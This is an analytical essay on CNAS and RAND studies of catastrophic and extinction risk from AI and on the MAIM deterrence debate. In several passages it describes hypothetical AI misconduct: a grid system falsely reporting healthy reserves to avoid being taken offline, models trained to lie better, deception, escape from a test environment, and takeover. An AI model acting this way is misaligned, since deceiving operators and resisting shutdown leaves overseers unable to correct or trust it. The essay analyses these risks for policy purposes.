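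CSIS offers the strongest evidence that work on biological misuse displaced work on loss of control. It published a full paper on AI-enabled bioterrorism with detailed recommendations, while its paper on grand strategy barely touched on uncontrolled AI. But displacement would mean that the biological work took staff or money that would otherwise have gone to loss of control, and nothing in CSIS's record suggests it was about to study that subject. Without the biological work, its analysts would more likely have written another paper about chips. Critics also charge that a focus on misuse distorts the government's priorities, which could be true even if no think tank moved researchers from one subject to the other.

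## 2024–2025: CNAS defines AI catastrophe for policymakers

Two months before their August 2024 CNAS paper on biological risk, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers published *Catalyzing Crisis*, a 42-page CNAS primer on AI disasters in general, which covers bioterrorism alongside financial crashes, accidental nuclear war and loss of control. Both came from outside alignment research. Drexel had worked on humanitarian projects for the United Nations and done investigative research in Xinjiang, China, and Withers had been a policy analyst in the New Zealand government.

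### Between bias and extinction

Drexel and Withers thought the public debate about AI had split between harms already under way, such as biased software, and human extinction. This made it easy to overlook the dangers in between, which mattered most for national security. People also used "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. When 28 countries agreed in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, an official might have taken this for a prediction about superintelligence and ignored it.

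To distinguish catastrophes from existential events, Drexel and Withers ranked crises by the level of government response they require. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, and the state at first cannot manage the effects or mismanages them, so that many people die or the economy suffers badly. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. This scale puts extinction in a separate category from catastrophe, whereas many writers count it as the worst kind of catastrophe.

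The CNAS definition is vaguer than Maas and colleagues' threshold of a million deaths, but it accounts for governments' influence on how bad an event becomes. Under this definition, the same power failure could be a disaster in a country with spare equipment and a catastrophe in one without, and nobody can be sure which it is until the response has succeeded or failed.

Without calling existential risk imaginary, Drexel and Withers argued that catastrophic risks were less speculative, that the capabilities behind them were closer to development, and that many were variants of dangers the government already ranked highly, such as a biological attack or nuclear escalation. In its press release, CNAS (2024) simply called catastrophic risks more likely. That is probably true, but the comparison also depends on severity, and nobody could recover from an existential event.

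### Four places to look for trouble

Drexel and Withers thought particular AI catastrophes were too hard to predict because they depend so much on how people build AI into other systems. Instead, they sorted 22 issues from earlier research into four "dimensions" of AI safety: new capabilities, technical failures, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions in which companies and states develop it. They expected most catastrophes to come from several of these issues at once.

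They also looked for warnings in past incidents involving finance, cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and nuclear command. In May 2010, for example, automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes, before they recovered most of the loss. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

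Neither case involved anything like modern AI, which supports the view that a machine does not need to be very intelligent to cause a crisis. But both ended well because people could still step in, and neither system had any tendency to stop them, so such comparisons are a better guide to accidents than to misalignment.

### A flawed system on the electricity grid

A month before the report came out, Jacob Stokes of CNAS warned that a civilian AI system might accidentally shut down electricity grids (Kine, 2024, *Putin and Xi plot sanction resistance*). For example, a utility might let AI software balance supply and demand across several states. The four dimensions suggest different ways this could go wrong.

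| Dimension | What might happen on the grid |
|---|---|
| New capabilities | The software can redirect power across the region in seconds, so a mistake spreads before anyone notices |
| Technical failures | Its developers rewarded it for cutting costs, and it learned to keep too little power in reserve for an ice storm |
| Integration into complex systems | Operators have trusted it for years and are out of practice, and each line that fails overloads the next |
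| Conditions of development | The supplier cut short its tests to win the contract ahead of a competitor |

An engineer who examined only the software would miss half of this. The integration row includes what researchers call the lumberjack effect, in which the more work people hand to automation, the worse they cope when it fails. The name comes from the saying that bigger trees fall harder. The framework also gives officials several places to intervene. They could require longer tests, make operators practise running the grid by hand, or keep more power in reserve whatever the software recommends.

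How serious the failure is depends on the response. The same software fault could cause an emergency in which a few towns lose power for an evening, or a catastrophe in which half the country is dark for weeks in January and Washington cannot restore power.

Now suppose the grid software learns that operators take it offline whenever reserves look low, so it begins to report healthy reserves that do not exist. Drexel and Withers list alignment and loss of control among the technical failures, so their framework has a place for this problem. But the problem does not register on their scale of crises, because the power is still on and no state has anything to respond to yet. An alignment researcher would worry most that the software has already made itself harder to correct.

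Gradual dependence on AI is also hard to place on the scale. If the utility's staff slowly lost the ability to run the grid without AI, people would have given up control without any crisis. Drexel and Withers included such "enfeeblement" as a contributor to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a later attempt at a similar framework, instead treats gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk in its own right, separate from sudden loss of control.

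These cases show a weakness in the distinction between catastrophic and existential risk. Because it separates outcomes by size, it may encourage officials to deal with the smaller ones now and treat the larger ones as a matter for philosophy. But misalignment could cause either. A model that deceives its operators might cause a blackout if it runs a power grid, and something much worse if it is far more capable and has wider access. Research on detecting such deception addresses both risks, so it would be a mistake to postpone it because the worst outcome seems remote.

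Still, the distinction was useful in Washington, because it let officials prepare for AI disasters without first deciding what they thought about superintelligence.

### What CNAS asked the government to do

Drexel and Withers made five recommendations. Officials, companies and journalists should stop confusing catastrophic risk with existential risk. Federal departments should build on Biden's executive order by studying what happens when AI enters high-risk fields such as finance and nuclear command. The government should support better testing of general-purpose models, plan for AI catastrophes that begin abroad, and work with allies on preventive measures such as norms for military AI.

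These recommendations were modest and included no licences for developers or limits on model size. Drexel and Withers judged in mid-2024 that AI did not yet significantly change catastrophic risk in any one field, at least not in obvious ways, so there was still time to build in safeguards. They also warned against fixating on worst cases at the expense of a technology essential to the United States. President Trump's revocation of Biden's order seven months later removed the basis for one recommendation but hardly affected the others.

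CNAS argued for safety partly on the grounds that an accident could turn the public against AI. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) supported this argument with the history of nuclear power. It cited an analysis that linked the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany shut down all 17 of its nuclear plants. The commentary therefore opposed reported plans to dismantle the federal AI Safety Institute.

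The nuclear comparison probably overstates what one accident can do, because American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before 1979 as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly. But the comparison was a shrewd argument to make to an administration that wanted American dominance in AI, because it presented safety as a condition of staying ahead.

### From "safety" to "security"

*Catalyzing Crisis* came out of what CNAS then called its AI Safety and Stability project. In July 2024 the project held a panel, *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security* (2024), with staff from the State Department, the House homeland security committee and the federal office for countering weapons of mass destruction. CNAS wrote the report for these officials.

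Open Philanthropy paid for much of this work. Its *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records $400,352 in 2018 for the outreach led by Danzig. Its *Center for a New American Security Work on AI Governance* records a July 2022 grant for AI policy of $4,816,710 over three years. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* shows an increase in that grant to $5,149,398, with an update in April 2024. Good Ventures also lists a later grant of $8,324,325 over another three years. The two AI grants total about $13.5 million, and Open Philanthropy filed both under potential risks from advanced AI.

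Drexel and Withers thanked Open Philanthropy for making *Catalyzing Crisis* possible. The foundation's interest in extreme risks helps explain why the report exists, but not why it turned readers' attention from extinction to nearer dangers.

By October 2025 CNAS had renamed the project AI Security and Stability, although its web address still contained "safety". Britain's AI Safety Institute had already become the AI Security Institute in February, and the Trump administration had taken "safety" out of the American institute's name in June. CNAS may well have wanted a name that the new administration would like, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

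The project's later publications are a better guide to its direction than its name. Of the eleven items that CNAS lists ahead of *Promethean Rivalry* on the project's page, five are mainly about chips, computing power or Chinese AI. At least one of the others, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), deals directly with AI risks and presents managing them as a way to support American leadership. The list also includes *Superpowers and AGI*, so the project did not abandon the larger questions.

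### China as the likeliest source

Drexel and Withers ended the survey of dangers in *Catalyzing Crisis* by arguing that AI catastrophes were especially likely to begin in China, because the Communist Party was pushing AI development hard, had a record of mishandling crises and censored news of accidents.

Drexel had made this case a year earlier with Hannah Kelley, also of CNAS, in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, which Foreign Affairs published on 30 May 2023, the same day as the statement on extinction. Drexel and Kelley pointed out that the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War took place at a power station. At Chernobyl, in 1986, a badly designed reactor and operators' mistakes released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb, and the authoritarian government's bungled response made matters worse. They feared that China's hurry to develop AI could lead to a similar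 accident while attention was on the arms race.

Censorship is a serious problem for safety because engineers learn from the failures they hear about. Chinese authorities restricted reporting on the 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou, which killed 40 people. But democracies have technological disasters too. Japan had the Fukushima accident, the only nuclear accident besides Chernobyl to receive the highest international severity rating.

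The most capable AI models have also come mainly from American companies, so new kinds of failure may well appear there first. The first publicly known escape of AI models from an isolated test environment, in July 2026, involved OpenAI. Drexel could fairly answer that the public might never hear about a similar incident in China.

### *Promethean Rivalry*

Drexel made a larger argument about China and the United States in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). He used "Promethean," after the Greek myth in which Prometheus stole fire from the gods, to describe technologies that change the human condition, as nuclear weapons and space travel had. He identified four areas where the two countries' choices about AI could have such effects: the norms of war, the power of states over their citizens, human genetics, and catastrophic risk.

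Catastrophic risk was the most hopeful of the four for diplomacy, though Drexel still rated the chance of cooperation only "medium-low". He thought American officials were hurting their own cause by talking so much about danger. Many developing countries suspected that safety rules would keep them from using AI fully, much as nuclear rules had divided states into haves and have-nots, and China encouraged the suspicion. Drexel also considered China's weak safety culture the most likely source of catastrophe. He reasoned that having more of the world use American AI instead of Chinese AI might reduce the danger more than limited agreements with Beijing would. He recommended extending the American lead as far as possible and saying less about risk abroad, while quietly continuing some diplomacy on AI safety.

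The report gives loss of control a clearer place than *Catalyzing Crisis* did. Drexel connected it to AI agents and compared it to NotPetya, Russia's 2017 cyberattack on Ukraine, which spread around the world and back to Russia. The comparison fits software that its makers cannot call back. It fits misalignment less well, because NotPetya spread and destroyed data as its programmers intended, and it did not adapt when people cleaned their machines. Drexel treated systems more intelligent than people as theoretical and focused on what would happen before anyone built one.

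On the whole, though, *Promethean Rivalry* is narrower than the earlier account. In 2024 Drexel and Withers had listed geopolitical competition among the conditions that make AI less safe. A year later Drexel recommended competing harder. He acknowledged that safety advocates would object, but argued that the race was already under way and that no better alternative was feasible. Even if he is right, the pressure on developers is just as dangerous. None of his seven recommendations covers testing American models, which *Catalyzing Crisis* had called for. Danzig's 2018 report, also for CNAS, had warned that pursuing superiority in this way was dangerous.

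Drexel's case depends on American systems being safer than the Chinese ones they displace, and on China remaining unwilling to cooperate. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, found some change on the second point. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reported that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still tied to geopolitical competition. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a new Chinese AI safety association that brings together existing institutions to represent the country abroad and advise its government. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear.

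An association like this is not proof that Chinese laboratories have become more careful, and it may exist partly to improve China's image. But it gives American officials someone to talk to about accidents that neither country wants, so it is harder to justify setting those talks aside to pursue a larger lead over China.

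## 2024–2025: RAND examines whether AI could cause extinction

While CNAS was turning readers' attention from extinction to nearer dangers, RAND was studying extinction at Congress's request. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to coordinate an assessment of what might devastate civilisation or end humanity within 30 years. The Act defined existential risk strictly, as the potential for human extinction, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). DHS gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it, which produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). Two members of that team, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, then joined Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, to write *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a narrower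 study of whether AI could kill every human being.

### AI among six hazards

The Act named six hazards, and Willis and colleagues reviewed the published research on each.

| Hazard | How likely | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
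| Pandemics | Human behaviour is making them more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Asteroids and comets | About once in 10 million years for an object 3 km wide | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, unclear what they do worldwide |

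AI differs from the other five risks because it has no physical force of its own. Willis and colleagues compared it to petrol poured on a fire because it makes existing dangers worse. Of the ways AI could lead to nuclear war, they thought the least likely was a badly designed system setting off a weapon that nobody meant to use. They thought people were much more likely to start a war because of bad advice from an AI or too much faith in its ability to find enemy missiles. Geist, who had discussed AI and nuclear war with Lohn in 2018, was on the assessment team. For pandemics, the team drew partly on RAND's research on biological attacks.

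The comparison with petrol fits misalignment less well than it fits misuse and accidents, because petrol has no aims and doesn't resist efforts to control it. Willis and colleagues described how training can go wrong. For example, developers who punish a system for lying can only punish the lies they detect, so they may teach it to lie better. Willis and colleagues classed this as a technical failure, however, and discussed an AI takeover separately, in about a page.

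There they fairly summarised the alignment researchers' argument about goals and resources. They called the likelihood of a takeover within a century unknowable and found "no compelling evidence" that one could happen within 30 years. They added that it was unclear how a loss of control would lead to catastrophe, and that such scenarios remained "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

The support for the 30-year judgement is thin. Willis and colleagues cited an article on AI consciousness and a paper questioning whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. But a system can resist correction without being conscious, and it can still gain new abilities gradually. The absence of compelling evidence is also a weak reason for confidence, since the team itself says hardly any evidence exists in either direction. RAND soon took up the subject. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security,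 and Technology* features a September 2026 paper on American strategy for superintelligence.

### How uncertain the rating was

The 2024 assessment is inconsistent about whether the risk from AI is growing. One table lists it as increasing over the next decade, but according to the summary, the uncertainties are too large to determine the change with any confidence. RAND used the more cautious wording in its newsletter announcement, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The findings on the size of the risk are also in tension. Willis and colleagues saw inadequate evidence that AI would add a global catastrophe within 30 years, yet they thought AI was about as likely as people to cause an environmental one, "which seems high as it is".

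Lacking better data, RAND reported surveys. In 2022, 559 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Similar surveys produced 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019. In another study, 80 people, including 32 with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

At one supereruption every 15,000 years, the chance of one in the next 30 years is about 0.2%. If the group of 80 was right, an AI catastrophe is more than 20 times as likely. But geologists can date old eruptions, whereas the 80 had no past AI catastrophes to count. Many of them had also studied existential risk, so they may have been unusually worried to begin with. The comparison is therefore not a reliable ranking of the two hazards, but it does show that weak evidence about AI is compatible with a risk far larger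 than some well-understood ones.

RAND's experts disagreed too. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) describes a panel at which Nidhi Kalra, who wrote about AI with Lathrop for the assessment, was less worried about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and inequality. Jeff Alstott feared that AI would help someone resurrect smallpox. Benjamin Boudreaux, who also worked on the assessment, expected a slow catastrophe in which people lose the institutions and agency they need for meaningful lives.

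For each hazard, Willis and colleagues listed ways to prevent, limit and recover from it, but for AI they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody knew what form a disaster would take. That uncertainty is instead a reason to prepare general measures, such as backup communications or a way to disconnect data centres. Five months later, Mitre told the Senate that the government should plan for losing control of AI.

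### The hypothesis of the 2025 study

Vermeer proposed the extinction study himself. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) wrote that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more tangible to him than AI doom. He also doubted that forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, would help policymakers much. He and his colleagues decided to examine how AI could cause extinction instead of guessing at the probability.

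RAND's researchers hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this, counting only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, so they did not have to address the dispute over what goals training produces.

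For the RAND study, three researchers took three threats that people commonly regard as existential and worked out what an AI would need to kill everyone with each. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, is wrong to call it a wargame, because nobody played a role.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and heat

Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads in total. Vermeer argued that even if an AI could launch them all, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

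This finding depends on the number of warheads and the physics of smoke, so it would hold however intelligent the AI was. The physics is not settled, though. The 2024 assessment, whose nuclear chapter Moon had worked on, allowed that ecological damage from a nuclear war could cause human extinction. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports on a Lancet study that also treats nuclear war as an extinction threat, though an unlikely one.

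A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive out of about 8.2 billion. Vermeer thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of people. However, even 800,000 survivors would be badly scattered. A city of a million would have about a hundred left, and they would have to find food and one another without working power or transport.

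Vermeer did not rely on this arithmetic alone, because he thought an engineered disease might kill nearly everyone it reached. Reaching communities that had cut themselves off would be harder. The AI would also need a way to keep running, since the power stations and data centres it depended on would stop as their staff died. The study could not establish whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

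Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer argued that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and less than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the Earth uninhabitable. An attacker would have to build a vast industry and hide its purpose from international monitors. According to the passages in The Sociable, the study called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

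Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on what it means. If it means that no means of extinction exists for an AI to use, the gases disprove it. If disproving it also requires showing that AI would contribute something decisive that human plotters could not manage themselves, the question is still open, and the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easier to defend.

From the three cases Vermeer and his colleagues drew up four things that an AI would need:

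- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer expected an AI trying to cause human extinction to fail if it lacked any of the four capabilities. He concluded that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible, and that someone might plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

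### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that works to raise public awareness of extinction risk, responded the following month. It saw no reason why a very advanced AI would confine itself to three methods that people had already thought of. Its main objection was that the study focused on whether AI could kill everyone, which conquerors rarely do to take a territory. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population.

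On this view, an AI needs only enough strength to end resistance. It might also use propaganda, or steal money and hire people to do what it cannot do itself. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method, even one that took centuries. The Observatory therefore regarded loss of control as the main catastrophe and extinction as something that might follow.

Part of this dispute is about words. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people who speak of AI "doom" may mean either extinction or loss of control. RAND's narrow question, whether AI could cause extinction, was legitimate and matched the definition in American law, but the Observatory was asking a different question.

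The Dutch example is weaker evidence than it seems. By the time of the bombing, the German army had overrun much of the country and was threatening to bomb another city, so the 1,150 deaths were only part of the reason the Dutch surrendered. An AI would first need an equivalent of that army, and the Observatory did not show how it would get one. The occupation also ended after five years because the Netherlands had allies abroad. Unless an AI controlled every country, it would still have to deal with the rest of the world.

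The point about deadlines is stronger, and it weakens the argument based on the number of survivors. Some 800,000 survivors can rebuild if the attack ends, but their prospects are much worse if the attacker remains capable and hostile. Vermeer's team partly recognised this. They expected an AI to need follow-up actions, and they warned that a reduced population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

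But having no deadline helps an AI only if it can maintain itself. An AI that depends on people to run power stations and replace chips has a reason to keep many of them alive, and those people have time to organise against it. The Observatory's argument therefore depends as much as Vermeer's own scenarios do on the last of his four capabilities, the ability to operate without human maintenance.

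The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. An AI that controlled key physical systems, deceived people and could run without human help would already be beyond human control, whatever its objective. Three of Vermeer's four conditions therefore nearly describe the Observatory's catastrophe. The two sides differ on the fourth, that the AI has the objective of causing extinction.

### What a study of three known methods can show

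That objective fits awkwardly into a study that set aside whether an AI would try. Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This is convincing for secretly manufacturing gases and hunting down isolated survivors, but it applies only to the three scenarios studied, two of which involve weapons. People have driven many species to extinction without meaning to, mostly by taking over their habitat, and Bostrom had warned that a superintelligence might do the same to people. The 2025 study's conclusion does not cover that possibility, though the 2024 assessment had mentioned a similar hypothesis, that a badly specified AI might use up the resources people need to live.

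*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) offers a useful way to judge such work. It uses the example of an argument that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test this argument, however accurate it is otherwise, and making up a speed for the Moon would not help. Similarly, a study that begins with an attack on a world run by people can show how hard the attack would be, but it cannot test the claim that an AI would take over first and act later.

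RAND had good reason to restrict the study to known methods, because nobody can calculate the effects of a weapon that nobody has imagined, and an argument that relies on one is impossible to check. Vermeer mentioned claims that a superintelligence would use nanotechnology to wipe people out, and it is hard to see how his team could have tested them. But the finding therefore applies only to known methods. It puts a limit on the harm an AI could do with today's warheads, for example, but not with technology it developed itself, and the ability to develop new technology is much of what makes superintelligence worrying.

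The gap in the analysis of combined methods is more avoidable, because the individual methods are known. Vermeer's team acknowledged that a capable attacker might use several methods together, and that a less lethal disease might be enough to cause extinction if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A finding that one method would leave survivors is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if another followed.

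### Whether the finding supports the advice

Vermeer opposed shutting down AI development as a precaution. He argued that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about the benefits of AI, and that society should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". This argument depends on the size of those benefits, which the study did not measure, and on the probability of extinction, which it deliberately avoided estimating. Knowing that extinction would be very hard to cause is not enough to establish how likely it is, because that also depends on how capable future systems become and what they try to do.

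Someone who values the benefits highly could also still want to wait. A 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 82 million people now alive, and a pause would postpone most of the benefits rather than destroy them. However, people who died waiting for a cure would lose everything, and a pause might not reduce the risk at all if other countries carried on. These considerations should decide the matter, but the 2025 study addressed none of them. The 2024 assessment listed a pause until developers established safety protocols as one way to reduce the risk, but did not recommend for or against it.

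Vermeer's other advice follows more naturally. He recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. Each measure removes or weakens a means of mass killing, regardless of who might use it, so it would be worthwhile even if AI never became dangerous. The nuclear proposal is the least obvious, given the finding that nuclear weapons alone could not cause extinction, but they could still kill billions or finish off the survivors of another catastrophe. He also supported research on AI safety because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms as well.

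The list of four capabilities could support more specific policies than these. Governments could limit which AI systems may control chemical plants or power grids, test models for deception, and make sure data centres cannot run for long without human staff. These measures would help against loss of control as well as extinction, and governments could adopt them without settling the argument between RAND and the Observatory. Vermeer later wrote a paper on how governments might respond to a rogue AI.

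## 2025–2026: Nuclear strategy applied to the AGI race

RAND's extinction study examined the threat AI systems might pose to people. A larger debate began in March 2025 over how governments might act against each other because of AI. Its participants borrowed heavily from nuclear strategy and feared that if one country came close to building AGI or superintelligence, a rival might attack the project before it succeeded.

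### Surprise attack in the 1950s

RAND's early work on protecting American bombers was largely Albert Wohlstetter's. The Air Force planned to fight from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, and Wohlstetter's team found that a surprise attack could destroy most of the aircraft there. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror", a 1959 article in Foreign Affairs, he argued more generally that nuclear weapons do not deter an enemy who can destroy them first. The weapons have to survive an attack, and their crews have to receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory and get through its defences. A large but exposed force may even invite an attack, because the enemy gains so much by striking first.

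Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked at RAND in the late 1950s, described how this temptation could reinforce itself. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each knows the other may shoot out of fear, so either may shoot first in self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It could lead two governments into a war that neither wanted if striking first gave an advantage.

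A secure second strike removes the advantage of attacking first. Nikita Lalwani, who studies AI and nuclear deterrence, defined it in an interview with 80,000 Hours as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, a first strike is suicidal, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Disarming a nuclear power in one blow has been nearly impossible because the attacker doesn't know where all the mobile launchers and submarines are, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*.

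Both superpowers also had time to protect their forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that if the United States had possessed a working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers, both sides would have been tempted to strike first. Weapons technology moved too slowly for such a gap to open. AI that greatly speeds up military research might not leave a rival as much time to adapt.

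### When sabotage would pay

A small calculation shows how a government might weigh an attack on a rival's AI project. The numbers are an illustration only, not estimates.

Suppose country B is trying to build superintelligence. Country A thinks the project has a 30% chance of success and counts living under B's domination as a loss of 100 units. If A does nothing, its expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If A sabotages the project, it loses 2 units through spending, exposed spies and lost trade, and it runs a 10% risk of a war that would mean a loss of 150 more. Its expected loss from sabotage is 2 + 0.1 × 150 = 17. If the sabotage is certain to work, it reduces A's expected loss from 30 to 17.

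More generally, sabotage pays when

s × p × L > C + w × W

where s is the chance that the sabotage works, p is the chance that B would otherwise succeed, L is A's loss if B does, C is the direct cost, w is the risk of war and W is the loss from war.

| Case | Expected loss avoided | Cost including risk of war | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage is certain to work | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 17 | Yes |
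| Sabotage works half the time | 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 | 17 | No |
| Sabotage works half the time, and B's chance of success is 40% | 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 | 17 | Yes |
| Sabotage is certain to work, and B is a trusted ally that might lose control | 0.3 × 0.2 × 400 = 24 | 17 | Yes |

Between the second and third cases, A's decision reverses because its estimate of B's chances rises from 30% to 40%, a difference that no intelligence agency could measure reliably. In the last case, A trusts B's intentions completely and would lose nothing if B kept control of its superintelligence. But A still has a reason to attack, because it sees a 20% chance that B would lose control, which it counts as a loss of 400 since the system would then threaten everyone.

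The calculation leaves out Schelling's point that B can make the same calculation. If B expects sabotage, it may hide its project, speed it up, or attack A's means of sabotage. Hiding the project makes sabotage less likely to work, speeding it up gives A less time to find out whether its fears are justified, and attacking makes war more likely.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed turning this temptation into a system of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt had run Google and chaired a national commission on AI and security, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. Alignment researchers, defence officials and technology companies all had reason to pay attention to at least one of them.

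Hendrycks and colleagues called their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They argued that a rough version of this already exists, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. A rival could start by spying, then secretly interfere with a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. They wanted governments to agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a minor operation for the start of a war.

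Other parts of the proposal follow Cold War models. Nuclear planners considered keeping military targets away from cities to limit civilian deaths, and Hendrycks and colleagues advised building large data centres in remote places for the same reason. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable to retaliation. By analogy, a state that wants stability should not protect its AI projects so heavily that rivals conclude it is about to bid for dominance.

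Under MAIM, states have two reasons to attack. A rival may use a superintelligence it controls to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system, which then becomes the threat itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, connected both dangers to what they called an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely without people. They thought even a country's allies would have good reason for alarm if it started one, as in the last case in the table.

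### RAND's objections

RAND published a reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, on 13 March 2025. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) took the danger of an AI race seriously but thought MAIM would make it worse. Hendrycks and Khoja answered them and other critics that September.

A country that threatens to attack has to know when to do it, and Rehman and colleagues saw no obvious threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed the recursion itself as the threshold, and added that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them. However, the gradual automation of research at AI companies is harder to notice than a power grid failure. Toner, Beers and colleagues at CSET later warned that an intelligence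 explosion might be difficult to detect in advance. Even a precise threshold would be little use if a recursion finished within days or weeks, as another critic, David Abecassis, feared. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years.

Observing a rival's progress is a more serious problem. The RAND researchers doubted that intelligence about it would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and expected each side to study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Jason Ross Arnold made a similar objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers. Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blamed the race rather than MAIM. They proposed verifying where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

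They are right that governments would fear each other with or without a doctrine. But under MAIM, governments would decide whether to attack by interpreting evidence that both sides admit is poor, and the inspections that would improve it don't exist yet. Inspectors might also have trouble telling a data centre used to design the next AI model from one serving ordinary customers.

RAND also objected that there are too many targets. Mazarr, one of the three researchers, wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay for RAND's AGI centre, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja thought far less would be enough, because the most advanced work needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply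 of the best chips depends on a few fragile links.

Which side is right depends on how concentrated the work is. If a country trains its best models at three sites, an attacker can ignore the others, but the victim can then spread the work out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubted that sabotage would reliably delay a project even by months. He also expected human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems took over more of the work and checked it for errors.

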